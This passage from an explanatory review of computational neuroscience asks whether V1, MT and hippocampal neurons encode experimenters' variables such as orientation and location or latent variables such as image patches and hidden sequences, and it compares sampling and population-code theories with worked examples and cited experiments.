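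Any number of variables can be decoded in this way, because anyone can invent another recipe. If "V1 represents s" meant only that a weighted sum of V1 activity yields a posterior over s, it would be as true of the morph as of orientation. This is why Shivkumar and colleagues question whether variables such as orientation describe the neural code economically. Describing the code in terms of patches takes one list of projective fields, but describing it in terms of experimenters' variables takes a new set of weights for every experiment.

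There is also a consequence for the dispute between the two coding theories. In this model, V1 activity is a sampling code over z and a probabilistic population code over s at the same time. If the patches are simply present or absent, a neuron's firing rate is proportional to the probability that its patch is present, and it is also related linearly to the logarithm of the probability of each orientation. Theorists had tended to treat these as alternatives, one of them going back to Horace Barlow in 1969. (Both descriptions hold together only as long as patches that switch on and off still average out to a good copy of the image.)

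The two descriptions correspond to the encoding and decoding traditions that Lange and colleagues distinguish, and in this simple model of V1 they found the two mathematically indistinguishable. An experiment showing that V1 follows a population code for orientation would therefore not count against sampling, unless it also showed that V1's latent variable is orientation. Haefner and colleagues note that the distinction would matter less if s fixed the value of z exactly, because the code for s would then have the same form as the code for z. A noisy grating leaves the intensities of the patches uncertain, so it doesn't meet that condition.

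### Limits of the linear model

Shivkumar and colleagues chose their model because its mathematics is tractable and because a single example is enough to show that the two codes can coexist. They do not claim that it describes V1 particularly well. One reviewer found the model biologically implausible, partly because it lacks the random, Poisson-like variation in spike counts that neuroscientists usually include. Another asked whether the derivation would work for internal models other than linear ones with bell-shaped noise.

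Complex cells are hard to explain if a projective field is a fixed pattern of light and dark. Swapping light and dark should then reverse the pattern's intensity, but a complex cell responds to both versions. A better model might include a latent variable such as "a contour at this angle, somewhere in this region". That would be closer to orientation, but it would still describe how strongly that kind of contour is present, not the stimulus's angle.

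The linear model also differs from the original population code in how it handles contrast. In the version by Ma and colleagues, one set of weights works at every contrast, so a brain area can use those weights without information about the contrast. In the linear model, the correct weights depend on the contrast. If the orientation pictures in the example had half the contrast, the average activity would be (0.4, 0.3). The estimate would still be 18.4°, but the original weights would make the decoder overconfident, with an exponent of 5 at the peak instead of the correct 2.5. Changes in overall brightness don't cause this problem, because one projective field typically absorbs them and the rest average to zero.

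Shivkumar and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model would remove the dependence on contrast. They point to *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016), which also treats V1 activity as samples but uses an internal model with a separate variable for contrast. Simulations with that model suggest that a single set of weights for orientation might work approximately, although nobody had shown this analytically.

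### The case for saying that V1 represents orientation

Someone who thinks V1 represents orientation can accept the whole derivation and still object that orientation has a special status the morph lacks. Pohl and colleagues use orientation in V1 as one of their main examples of a mature line of research, one that has evidence on every relation they consider relevant to representation. Complex cells respond to orientation regardless of where the stripes fall. Individual neurons respond more at higher contrast, but researchers have decoded orientation from whole populations in a way that contrast does not affect.

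Weighted sums can also decode orientation from the responses of real neurons. Graf, Kohn and colleagues (2011) recorded from populations of V1 neurons in anaesthetised monkeys and combined their responses to calculate the log likelihood of each orientation. They first derived the weights from assumptions about the neurons' responses, then built a decoder from the recorded data. *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* used orientation as a common measure for comparing layers. Standard measures of selectivity gave no clear answer about how the layers differ, so the researchers compared how well they could tell orientations apart using neurons from each layer.

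These results show that information about orientation is available in V1, but not whether the brain uses it. Much of the evidence on that question comes from animals that judge orientation while researchers record from V1. They usually measure choice probability, using trials on which the stimulus was the same but the animal's answers differed. Choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired more before an answer that matched its preferred orientation than before the other answer. As *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* explains, 0.5 means that the neuron's response carries no information about the choice, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly.

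In Nienborg (2011), *Predicting perceptual decisions from the activity of individual sensory neurons*, two monkeys viewed flickering noise and decided which of two orientations, 90° apart, it contained. The mean choice probability in V1 was 0.55, a small effect but significantly above chance in each animal. Pohl and colleagues cite later work in which the activity of single V1 neurons predicted monkeys' reports even when the stimulus had no orientation signal, and in which an artificial network predicted monkeys' answers to repeated presentations of the same stimulus from V1 population activity. They take these results to suggest that random fluctuations in V1 cause the animals to perceive different orientations.

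Other laboratories have had mixed results. Goris, Ziemba and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of choice formation and choice-correlated activity in macaque visual cortex*, trained two monkeys to make fine judgements of orientation. Both the monkeys and their neurons were highly sensitive to orientation, but neural activity correlated with choices in only one monkey.

Lange, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues (2023), in *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1*, tried to replicate and extend the earlier findings. On each trial, coloured targets told the monkey whether to distinguish 0° from 90° or 45° from 135°, and the monkey then saw 26 noise images in just over a second. Many of the recorded neurons were well tuned, and the monkeys' behaviour showed that they switched between the two tasks. But V1 activity contained little information about the monkeys' choices,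 and the neurons most sensitive to the task were not consistently the ones that best predicted those choices. Lange and colleagues suggest that choice signals in early visual areas may reflect perceptual learning in animals with very long training, rather than being a normal feature of judging orientation.

Even a reliable correlation between V1 activity and decisions would not show which causes the other, because V1 receives signals from later areas and a forming decision could change its activity. Nienborg found evidence for this in V2, the next visual area, while monkeys judged depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images. If V2 activity drove the decisions, the stimulus's influence on the decision and the choice-related activity should have risen and fallen together, but they moved in opposite directions during a trial. Nienborg proposes that signals from later areas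 produce at least part of the correlation, and that they reach only areas where neurons with similar preferences lie next to each other. V1 has such a map for orientation but not for depth, which would explain why earlier experiments on depth found no choice signals in V1.

Even if V1 activity does affect the animals' judgements, the patch account predicts this too. In the two-pixel example, a random fluctuation might change the average activity from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.7). A later brain area with the right weights for orientation would then compute 22.5° instead of 18.4°, and a monkey deciding whether the angle was more than 20° would change its answer. The V1 neurons would have affected a judgement about orientation even though each one represented the brightness of a pixel. The same would presumably happen with a monkey trained to report the morph.

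The behavioural evidence therefore supports the claim that the brain can read orientation from V1, and probably does in trained animals. Neuroscientists often mean this when they say that V1 represents orientation, but the evidence doesn't show that orientation is a variable in V1's own internal model. Pohl and colleagues list as an open question how later areas extract orientation from V1 activity.

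### Testing the patches directly

To compare the two accounts, an experimenter needs stimuli for which the patch model makes its own predictions. Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner (2025), in *How to test Bayesian models using neural data*, propose using metamers, different images that should produce the same posterior over a latent variable z. The term comes from colour vision, where it refers to physically different lights that look the same. If the internal model is right, a neuron that carries this posterior should respond identically to all the metamers, whether the brain uses samples, a population code or some other scheme. Researchers could then identify z before working out how the brain encodes the posterior.

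For a single patch in a sparse coding model, the metamers are approximately all the images that overlap with its projective field by the same amount. In the two-pixel example, the first neuron's response depends only on the first pixel. A grating at 18.4° and full contrast gives that pixel a brightness of 0.8, and so does a grating at 0° and 80% contrast, so the model predicts the same response to both.

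One matching pair would prove little, because any neuron that prefers 0° and fires more at higher contrast will respond equally to some high-contrast grating at another angle and some lower-contrast grating at 0°. The test is hard to pass only if the model specifies the pairs in advance and the gratings in each pair also differ in other ways, such as stripe width. Lengyel and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated neurons, including a sparse coding model of V1, where they already knew which latent variables the activity represented.

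## How the choice of variable changes the meaning of contrast and response variability

When a grating has low contrast, people and animals are less certain of its orientation. If V1 activity represents a posterior, how this uncertainty should appear in V1 depends on which variable the posterior is over. Neural sampling seems to fail if that variable is orientation, but not if it is the intensity of a patch.

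### Tuning curves that grow without narrowing

A typical V1 neuron fires more when a grating's contrast increases, but its orientation tuning curve keeps roughly the same width. Nowak and Barone (2009), in *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells*, cite studies that found this in cats, ferrets and squirrels. Higher contrast multiplies the neuron's response at every orientation by about the same factor, so the neuron also fires more for gratings some way from its preferred orientation.

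Suppose V1 neurons sampled orientation. Each neuron would stand for a small range of angles and fire whenever the current sample fell in that range, so its firing rate would be proportional to the posterior probability of those angles. In a hypothetical example, the posterior is a bell curve around the true angle, with a standard deviation of 20° at low contrast and 10° at high contrast. The experimenter shows a grating 20° away from a neuron's preferred angle. The neuron fires at 61% of its peak rate for that contrast when contrast is low, and at 14% when contrast is high. Its absolute rate falls by more than half because the clearer image has made its preferred angle less likely, whereas the firing rates of real neurons rise with contrast.

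Haefner and colleagues describe a third theory, distributed distributional codes, which has the same difficulty. In this theory, a neuron's firing rate is the average of its tuning function over the posterior, so a narrower posterior over orientation should again narrow the measured tuning. Probabilistic population codes avoid this problem because doubling the whole population's activity can represent the same angle with more confidence. If V1's variable is orientation, the evidence from contrast seems to settle the dispute in favour of probabilistic population codes.

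The evidence from primates is less consistent. Nowak and Barone flashed gratings at anaesthetised marmosets for 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eyes rest on one spot, and mixed three contrasts at random. The median tuning width at low contrast was 76% of the width at high contrast. When they kept the contrast constant for at least 20 seconds, so that the neurons could adapt to it, it was 85%. The tuning curves widened as contrast rose, so this exception doesn't support the idea that V1 samples orientation.

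### One neuron that samples the intensity of a patch

Now suppose that a neuron samples the intensity, z, of a single patch, and that the internal model is:

o = z × patch + noise

The patch has unit length, meaning that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. The prior over z is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise in each pixel has a variance of 0.25. If the match, m, is the overlap between an image and the patch, Bayes' rule gives another bell curve:

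posterior variance = 1 / (1/1 + 1/0.25) = 0.2

posterior mean = 0.2 × m / 0.25 = 0.8m

As in the two-pixel example, let the match be c cos 2θ for a grating with contrast c at an angle θ from the neuron's preferred orientation. The neuron's average activity, measured relative to its resting rate, is then:

| Angle from preferred | Mean at contrast 0.5 | Mean at contrast 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.40 | 0.80 |
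| 15° | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 30° | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the contrast doubles every entry. Both curves fall to half their peak at 30°, so they have the same width. The posterior variance stays at 0.2 because its formula does not include m.

Contrast affects the quality of the evidence when the unknown is the angle, but it is part of what is inferred when the unknown is the intensity of a patch. In the second case, doubling a grating's contrast doubles the patch's intensity, so the neuron's samples are twice as large on average, with the same spread.

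This simple model omits a feature of real neurons that affects tuning width. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and many stay silent until their input crosses a threshold. If this neuron fired only when its average activity exceeded 0.3, it would respond to gratings within about 21° of its preferred angle at half contrast and within about 34° at full contrast. Neuroscientists call this widening the iceberg effect, and Nowak and Barone explain that its absence in cats and other animals was evidence against early models of V1. A sampling model therefore has to keep tuning width constant across contrasts in spike rates as well as in the sampled quantity.

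### Adding contrast to the internal model

The one-neuron model also predicts that variability stays the same at every contrast, whereas real V1 responses become less variable relative to their mean as contrast rises. Orbán and colleagues account for this with a model that has a separate variable for contrast, which multiplies all the patches:

o = c × (z₁ × patch 1 + z₂ × patch 2 + …) + noise

In the full model the brain has to infer c as well. If we treat c as known and keep the other numbers from the example, the result for one neuron is:

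posterior variance = 1 / (1 + c²/0.25)

posterior mean = posterior variance × c × m / 0.25

| Contrast | Peak of tuning curve | Angle at half the peak | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blank screen) | 0 | none | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30° | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 30° | 0.2 |

A blank screen gives no information about the patches, so the posterior is the same as the prior. As contrast rises, the image constrains the intensities more tightly. The added certainty appears as lower variability, while the tuning curve keeps its width. In simulations by Orbán and colleagues that included a firing threshold, spike rates also had tuning curves of roughly constant width.

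Most of the model's parameters were set from natural images, and three were tuned to recordings from V1. The model also matched several other results. In anaesthetised cats, the membrane voltage of V1 neurons varied less at high contrast, whether or not the grating was at the preferred angle. In awake monkeys, the Fano factor (the variance of the spike count divided by its mean) also fell as contrast rose, and differences in average firing did not explain the fall. Rotating the grating changed the mean spike count but left the Fano factor about the same. The model predicts this because rotating a grating changes which patches are present without making their intensities harder to infer.

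### Ambiguous motion in area MT

Many neurons in area MT, a region of visual cortex, are strongly tuned to the direction of motion. If they sample the velocity of what the animal sees, their responses should vary more when the stimulus has an ambiguous velocity. Haefner and colleagues report that an analysis of many MT neurons found no such increase in variability. This result contradicts neural sampling if velocity is the variable that MT neurons sample.

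Haefner and colleagues reply that MT may represent something else, such as whether small elements of motion are present. When a long diagonal edge moves behind a round hole, the view through the hole is the same whether the edge moves sideways, upwards or at some angle in between, so its velocity is ambiguous. But it may still be clear that a piece of edge is drifting across the hole. There would then be little uncertainty about whether this piece is present, so a neuron that sampled its presence would not be expected to become more variable.

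Both the finding and the reply are weaker than their counterparts in V1. Haefner and colleagues cite the finding as a private communication from the neuroscientist Eero Simoncelli and give no numbers, so a reader cannot judge how large an increase the analysis would have detected. They reply only that motion elements "might make different predictions", without deriving those predictions from a model as Orbán and colleagues did for contrast.

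### Why noisier images need not make neurons more variable

Shivkumar and colleagues give a more general reason to separate uncertainty about s from variability. In the population code for orientation that they derived from samples of patches, the posterior over s depends on the samples only through their average, while variability reflects uncertainty about z. In the two-pixel example, halving the contrast increases the standard deviation of the posterior over orientation from about 9° to about 20°, but the variance of each neuron's samples need not change.

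Adding noise to the images can have the same effect. Suppose an experimenter sprinkles random specks over a grating, and the specks happen to lower its match with the patch from 1 to 0.7. In the first one-neuron model, the average activity falls from 0.8 to 0.56 and the variance remains 0.2. The orientation is now harder to judge, but the neuron is no more variable. (If the animal learned to expect noisier images, its internal model could change. With a noise variance of 0.5 in place of 0.25, the posterior variance would rise to 0.33.)

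This comparison works only if the experimenter shows exactly the same specks each time. If new specks made the match vary from trial to trial with a variance of 0.1, the neuron's average activity would vary with a variance of 0.8² × 0.1 = 0.064. The total variance would rise to 0.264, and a researcher might mistake the increase for evidence of sampling. Haefner and colleagues point out that changes in the input change the posterior under any coding scheme.

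This also complicates comparisons between studies. Walker and colleagues explain that researchers who assume a sampling code measure uncertainty from the spread of neural activity, while those who assume a population code calculate it from the probability of the activity given s. If V1 samples patches, the two methods measure uncertainty about different unknowns, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Walker and colleagues add that studies of sampling codes have rarely tested whether the measured uncertainty affects behaviour.

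### An experiment that changes the prior

In *An information-theoretic framework for optimizing experimental design to distinguish probabilistic neural codes*, Kuo and Walker (2026) propose a test that doesn't rely on variability. They compare two hypotheses about early visual areas. Under likelihood coding, activity carries only the evidence from the current image, p(o|s), and later areas combine it with the prior. Under posterior coding, activity already includes the prior. They treat the original population codes as an example of likelihood coding and neural sampling as an example of posterior coding.

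In the proposed experiment, an animal judges the orientation of gratings in two contexts, and a cue indicates the current context. Orientations cluster around a different angle in each context. Likelihood coding predicts the same response to the same image in both contexts, while posterior coding predicts different responses.

The researchers would then train two artificial networks to decode the recorded activity. The likelihood decoder extracts the likelihood, which the researchers multiply by the correct prior for the context. The posterior decoder extracts the posterior from the activity alone. The "information gap" is the difference between the two decoders' expected errors when both perform as well as possible.

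A case with only two possible orientations shows where the gap comes from. Suppose that 80% of gratings are tilted left in context A and 80% are tilted right in context B, and that the two contexts are equally common. For an image too faint to favour either tilt, the correct posterior is 80% left in context A and 20% left in context B. If the neurons carry only the likelihood, their activity is the same in both contexts, so the posterior decoder can do no better than output 50% each time. It loses 0.28 bits on average for this image, while the likelihood decoder loses nothing.

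The gap is up to ten times smaller if the neurons encode the posterior. The likelihood decoder then fails only when two different images, one in each context, produce the same posterior and therefore the same activity. This makes posterior coding harder to detect. If the two contexts' priors are too similar, the context barely affects the posterior, but if they are too far apart, the animal rarely sees the same orientation in both contexts. For low-contrast gratings, Kuo and Walker recommend bell-shaped priors with centres about 30° apart and standard deviations of about 20°. At higher contrasts, the best priors are narrower and closer together.

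Kuo and Walker tested their formulas on simulated neurons. They also analysed 169 sessions of existing recordings from the mouse visual system, in which all orientations were equally common and there was only one context. The two decoders performed equally well, as the theory predicts for such an experiment, so these recordings cannot distinguish between the hypotheses.

Both hypotheses are about orientation, however, and the design is harder to interpret if V1 represents patches. In the derivation by Shivkumar and colleagues, the experimenter's prior, p(s), is part of the decoder and does not affect the neurons. The neurons use a prior over patch intensities, z, which the brain learned from a lifetime of images. If a cue about today's gratings does not change that prior, V1 will respond identically in both contexts and the likelihood decoder will perform better. The researchers would then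 conclude that V1 carries likelihoods, even though its neurons were sampling from a posterior over z.

They would learn more from a difference between contexts. Suppose that in context A, signals from later areas raised the prior mean for a near-vertical patch from 0 to 0.5. In the first one-neuron model, the posterior mean would become 0.8m + 0.1, so the neuron would fire more in context A for the same image. If the researchers ruled out other effects of the cue, such as a shift in attention, the increase would count against pure likelihood coding whether the variable was orientation or patches, but it would not show that the posterior was about orientation. The method could be adapted, since the calculation works with other models of how images arise, but the researchers would first have to specify how each context changes the prior over patches.

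### Whether a new choice of z can rescue sampling from any result

When sampling seemed to fail as an account of both V1 and MT, its defenders replied that the experimenters had assumed the wrong variable. Haefner and colleagues cite the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, who complained about Bayesian "just so stories", in which a researcher adjusts the assumptions until they fit the data.

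For V1, the history partly answers this charge, because patches were not invented to explain away contrast-invariant tuning. When Patrik Hoyer and Aapo Hyvärinen first proposed in 2003 that neural variability reflects sampling, the variables in their model were already the intensities of patches learned from natural images. Fixing z in this way also allows new tests of the theory.

One of these tests concerns the area around a neuron's receptive field. In models with a contrast variable, a larger image provides more evidence about contrast. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a noiseless example in which the input is 10 and equals contrast times intensity. If contrast is probably between 1 and 2, intensity is probably between 5 and 10. If the surroundings show that contrast is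 probably between 4 and 5, intensity is probably between 2 and 2.5, which is both lower and less uncertain. So extending an image beyond the receptive field should make the neuron less variable, even though the image inside the field is unchanged.

Festa and colleagues checked this in recordings from 261 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques. The Fano factor differed significantly between small and large natural images in 127 neurons, and 91.3% of those were less variable for the large images. The average Fano factor fell from 1.22 to 1.15, a smaller drop than the model predicted. In a separate experiment on an awake macaque, they compared images smaller than the receptive field with larger images that produced about the same average firing, and the Fano factor was 25.7% lower for the larger ones. This is hard to explain if variance just follows the mean. But the result supports the model's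 multiplication of contrast and intensity more than any particular set of patches, because a version trained on random noise made qualitatively similar predictions.

Another test can be run without knowing what z is. If an internal model is well adapted to the world, its posteriors, averaged over natural inputs, must equal its prior. Under sampling, activity in darkness should reflect the prior, so its distribution should match that of activity evoked by natural images. The match should be worse for artificial images. Orbán and colleagues found both patterns in their model and in recordings from awake ferrets, where spontaneous activity resembled responses to a natural film more closely than it resembled responses to gratings or blocks of noise. Had the ferrets' neurons failed this test, defenders of the theory could not have explained the failure by choosing a different z. They would have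 had to argue that the ferrets' internal model was poorly adapted, or that the brain does not treat darkness as an absence of information.

Haefner and colleagues regard this match as perhaps the only result they reviewed that clearly favours one theory, since population codes and distributed distributional codes seem much less able to explain it. Contrast-invariant tuning is compatible with sampling if z is taken to be patches, but it doesn't favour sampling, because it is also compatible with population codes.

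They also suggest switching off a brain area with cooling or light. Under a sampling code, silence in that area means certainty that its variables are zero, so neurons in connected areas should become less variable. Under a population code, silence means that the area provides no information, so average activity in connected areas should fall.

The charge is stronger in MT, where the alternative variable appeared only after the prediction failed and remains a suggestion. To answer it, a defender of sampling would need to derive a set of motion elements from natural films, as Olshausen and Field did with photographs. They would then need to calculate how variable the neurons' responses should be for each ambiguous stimulus before looking at the recordings.

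## Location in the hippocampus: place cells and hidden sequences

The motion elements that might explain the MT results are still only a suggestion, but for the hippocampus, researchers have built working models of an alternative variable. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that supports navigation and memory for events. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered that some of its neurons fire when a rat is in one part of its surroundings and are nearly silent elsewhere. Neuroscientists call these neurons place cells, and the area in which a cell fires is its place field.

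To find a place field, researchers track a rat with a camera while electrodes record the cell's spikes. They divide a floor plan of the room into small squares, count the spikes the cell fired while the rat was in each square, and divide by the time the rat spent there. If the rat spent 4 seconds in a square and the cell fired 20 times, the rate is 5 spikes per second, or 5 Hz. A place field is therefore a tuning curve in two dimensions, with location as the stimulus parameter s.

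Dileep George, who helped develop one of the alternative models, points out in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2022), *Treating space as a sequence*, that the researchers have the floor plan, but the rat has only sights, smells, sounds, touch and the sense of its own movement. When a room changes and place fields move, vanish or appear, neuroscientists call it "remapping". George observes that even using this word means assuming that the cells encode locations.

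### One corridor on two journeys

Suppose a rat runs up a corridor, turns left for food, returns to the start, runs up the corridor again and turns right, and keeps alternating. In the middle of the corridor, one cell fires at 10 Hz before left turns and is silent before right turns. The rat makes 20 runs and spends one second in the middle each time.

| Runs included | Time in mid-corridor | Spikes | Rate |
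|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 20 s | 100 | 5 Hz |
| 10 ending left | 10 s | 100 | 10 Hz |
| 10 ending right | 10 s | 0 | 0 Hz |

A map of the whole session shows an ordinary place field with a peak of 5 Hz, although the cell didn't fire at 5 Hz on any run. If the rat had gone left on 15 of the 20 runs, the peak would have been 7.5 Hz. The rat's location in mid-corridor is the same on every run, so splitting the runs by turn shows that something other than location determines whether the cell fires.

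The data do not yet show what that something is. In strict alternation, every run that ends on the left follows a run that ended on the right, so the cell could reflect where the rat is going or where it has been. The rat's mistakes would help distinguish the two. If the rat came from the right and wrongly turned right again, the cell would fire if it reflects where the rat has been, but not if it reflects where the rat is going.

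Some hippocampal neurons, called splitter cells, fire differently on a shared stretch of two routes with different pasts or futures (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023, *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal*). *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* describes the effect as depending on information that is absent from the animal's sensory and motor patterns at that moment. On that account, the effect is not explained by the rat leaning to one side or looking in a different direction before a left turn.

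The effect also depends on the task. *Coincidence Detection of Place and Temporal Context in a Network Model* reports that researchers first failed to find splitter cells in a Y-shaped maze. Later experiments showed that a reward at the base of the shared corridor prevents the effect, possibly because the reward marks a fresh start, after which the previous turn matters less.

### Laps, landmarks, walls and goals

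Other findings cast doubt on the idea that a place cell simply encodes location. When mice ran several laps of a rectangular track for each reward, some cells that fired at one point on the track fired much more strongly there on one particular lap. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments in which some place fields moved with a landmark or reward, while others stayed fixed in the room.

The shape of the enclosure also affects place fields. In 1996, O'Keefe and Neil Burgess recorded from rats in a box they could lengthen. Some fields that had one peak in the original box had two in the longer one, and which peak was active depended on the rat's direction of travel. The left-hand peak appeared mostly when the rat ran to the right.

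In *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template*, Dabaghian, Brandt and Frank had rats run in near-darkness along a U-shaped track that could change shape. The place fields kept their order along the track even when its segments pointed in quite different directions. Dabaghian and colleagues compare the hippocampal map to a subway map, which shows how stations connect but need not show distances or angles correctly. Their reviewers replied that the experiment never changed which parts of the track were connected. They also suggested that the hippocampus might represent two-dimensional geometry in rooms where the geometry is reliable, which it was not in this experiment.

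Goals also affect place cell firing. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded from rats on a maze that let them measure a cell's preferred direction at each choice point. A typical cell fired most when the rat headed towards a particular spot. These spots clustered near the goal and moved when the experimenters moved the goal.

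*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) proposes that place cells encode a single variable, rather than separate variables for location, lap number, distance from landmarks, distance from walls and direction relative to a goal.

### A model that never receives a location

Their model, the clone-structured causal graph, receives a sequence of observations, such as "grey floor with a wall ahead", and actions, such as "turn left". Many places look alike, so the current observation does not determine where the animal is.

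The model therefore gives each observation several hidden copies, called clones. All the clones of "grey floor" produce the same observation, but each can have different connections to what comes before and after. George's example is the word "bank": one clone could come to represent a river bank and another a bank that holds money. The active clone is the model's latent variable, z.

We can describe what the rat in the corridor observes with only three observations: corridor, left arm and right arm. If we leave out the actions, its experience is the sequence corridor, left, corridor, right, corridor, left, and so on. A model with one state per observation can learn only that left and right are equally likely after the corridor, so it gives a run of ten correct alternations a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001.

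Now suppose that the corridor has two clones, C₁ and C₂, and that the model has learned these transitions:

C₁ → left → C₂ → right → C₁

Only the first turn is uncertain, because the starting clone is unknown. The probability of the same ten turns is now 0.5.

The learning method, expectation-maximisation, adjusts the transition probabilities between clones to make the observed sequence as probable as possible. It starts with random probabilities, uses them to estimate which clone was active at each step, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. It can learn to distinguish left-bound from right-bound runs without being given labels for them. It can also let several histories share a clone when the difference between them does not affect what comes next. If A and B are each followed by D and then E, while C is followed by D and then F, the same clone of D can be used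 after A and B, but a different one is needed after C.

After learning, the model works out which clone is probably active. With o for observations and a for actions, the activity of clone i at step n is a posterior probability:

rᵢ(n) = p(zₙ = i | o₁, …, oₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

At each step, the model updates the previous probabilities using the learned transitions for the action just taken, sets to zero the probability of every clone that does not match the new observation, and rescales the rest to add up to one.

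Suppose we put the rat in the corridor with no clue to its last turn, so C₁ and C₂ each have a probability of 0.5. The rat then enters the left arm, which only C₁ leads to, so on its next run through the corridor C₂ has a probability of 1. After that, the two clones alternate. If a neuron's firing rate were 10 Hz times the probability of C₁, it would behave like the cell in the table, and its place field, averaged over runs, would peak at 5 Hz.

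The probabilities of C₁ and C₂ add up to 1 whenever the rat is in the corridor, whichever way it turns next. Another brain area could therefore read location from the clones, much as it could read orientation from patches in V1, even though no clone represents location alone.

Raju and colleagues tested whether this kind of learning could recover the layout of a whole room. Their simulated animal explored a 7-by-7 grid of squares by stepping forward or turning left or right, and saw only a small area around itself. The room has 196 combinations of position and heading but only 117 different views. After 50,000 steps, the model had learned a network of clones that matched the room's layout, with four clones for each square, one per heading. It had received no coordinates and no information that the room was flat. In this room, z corresponds to location and heading because the animal's history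 of views and movements determines both.

### The experiments that the model reproduces

The model explains the effect of stretching a box without any measure of distance. In a room nine columns wide with a plain floor, a clone that stands for the fourth column is active after the animal takes three steps from the left wall or five steps from the right wall. If we widen the room to 15 columns, the same step counts make the clone active at column 4 when the animal comes from the left and at column 10 when it comes from the right. A map of the clone's activity that combines both directions shows one field with two peaks.

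In simulations by Raju and colleagues, the fields of some clones did split in this way when a room grew, but a clone whose view included part of a corner kept its single field in every room. Each peak of a split field depended on the direction of travel, as in O'Keefe and Burgess's rats. Raju and colleagues say the standard geometric explanation, in which place cells combine signals about distances to walls, does not account for this effect of direction.

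They compared the model with 11 published experiments, and several results follow from the same idea. When they moved a landmark, some clones gained a second field at the same distance and direction from the landmark's new position. When they trained the model on three laps followed by a reward, different clones were most active on different laps and less active on the others. When they then added a fourth lap before the reward, the clones for lap three became active on laps three and four.

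The most informative comparisons vary either location or history while keeping the other the same. On repeated laps, the animal is in the same place with a different history, and the activity differs. When different places have the same history, the activity can be similar. In two identical rooms that face the same way, rats' place fields often repeat, and so do the fields of the model's clones. In a maze made of parallel corridors joined at their ends, a cell may fire at the same point in one corridor after another, but only when the rat is crossing the maze in one direction. The model reproduces this too. This repetition would not be expected if the cells encoded location in the building.

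Locked doors produced a more puzzling result. Rats in a maze of four connected rooms changed their routes when experimenters locked some of the doors, but their place fields stayed the same. The experimenters concluded that place cells do not encode how places are connected. Raju and colleagues reply that the connections may be stored in the links between cells, while the cells' activity shows only where the animal is in the network. When they altered the links in the model to match the locked doors, it planned suitable new routes while its place fields hardly changed. (Dabaghian and colleagues cite another laboratory's experiments in which closing passages did change place cell activity, so the evidence on doors is mixed.)

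The model failed to reproduce one result from rats. When experimenters joined two identical rooms facing opposite directions, rats' place fields stopped repeating, perhaps because the rats kept track of which way they were facing. The model's fields still repeated, and became mostly distinct only after Raju and colleagues retrained the model with an asymmetrical connection between the rooms, or gave it a compass-like signal as an extra input. This suggests that rats have a sense of direction that a sequence of views and turns does not supply by itself.

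### Whether place-field maps create the anomalies

Raju and colleagues also argue that many puzzling findings about the hippocampus "might be artifacts of Euclidean place field mapping". A Euclidean map treats the room as ordinary flat space. In their view, a researcher who collapses a sequence of activity onto a floor plan and then describes the result in terms of distances and boundaries mistakes an effect of the code for the code itself.

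The corridor and the stretched room support this. In both, a cell has a simple relationship to the animal's history, but its map is misleading because it averages over different histories. The simulated animal also has no knowledge of the map, since it plans routes by passing signals between clones and never computes a place field.

But researchers can correct the mistake with the same kind of map, by drawing separate maps for left-bound and right-bound runs or for each direction of travel. This is how they found these effects in rats. Raju and colleagues themselves use place fields to compare their clones with real neurons. They mostly compare patterns, such as whether a field splits or repeats, rather than predicted and recorded firing rates. These comparisons show that hidden sequences are enough to produce many of the findings, but they do not rule out a code for location that other variables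 modify.

### Samples of future paths

The choice between location and a broader variable also affects the dispute over sampling and population codes. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* (Ujfalussy and Orbán, 2022) compared these codes directly in the hippocampus. While a rat moves, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls 6 to 10 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within one cycle, the position that a researcher can decode from the place cells moves from slightly behind the rat to some way in front of it. A rat is less certain of where it will be than of where it has just been, so its uncertainty about its position should grow over each cycle.

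Ujfalussy and Orbán analysed existing recordings from four rats over eight sessions. The rats searched for food in a 2-by-2-metre arena with 36 food wells, while electrodes recorded from dozens to hundreds of cells at once in CA1, a subdivision of the hippocampus. Early in a theta cycle, the decoded position best matched where the rat had been about 100 milliseconds before. Late in the cycle, it best matched where the rat would be about 500 milliseconds later, and the decoded positions were more spread out.

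When Ujfalussy and Orbán simulated a rat with 200 place cells, that spread appeared under every code, so it could not be used to tell the codes apart. They therefore looked for patterns in the simulations that differed between the codes. In one of these codes, the cells encode only the most likely path and no uncertainty.

| Code | Pattern expected as a cycle proceeds | Pattern in the recordings |
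|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic population code | Total firing falls | Total firing was highest near the uncertain end |
| Distributed distributional code | A more diverse set of cells fires together | No consistent change |
| Most likely path only | Differences between successive cycles grow more slowly than the decoding error | They grew faster |
| Sampling | Differences between successive cycles grow faster than the decoding error | They grew faster |

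The last pattern appeared in all eight sessions and was stronger than in the simulations of sampling. Ujfalussy and Orbán explain this with evidence that successive samples tend to differ, so that a path veering left is often followed by one veering right. This would let the rat consider the range of possibilities with fewer samples.

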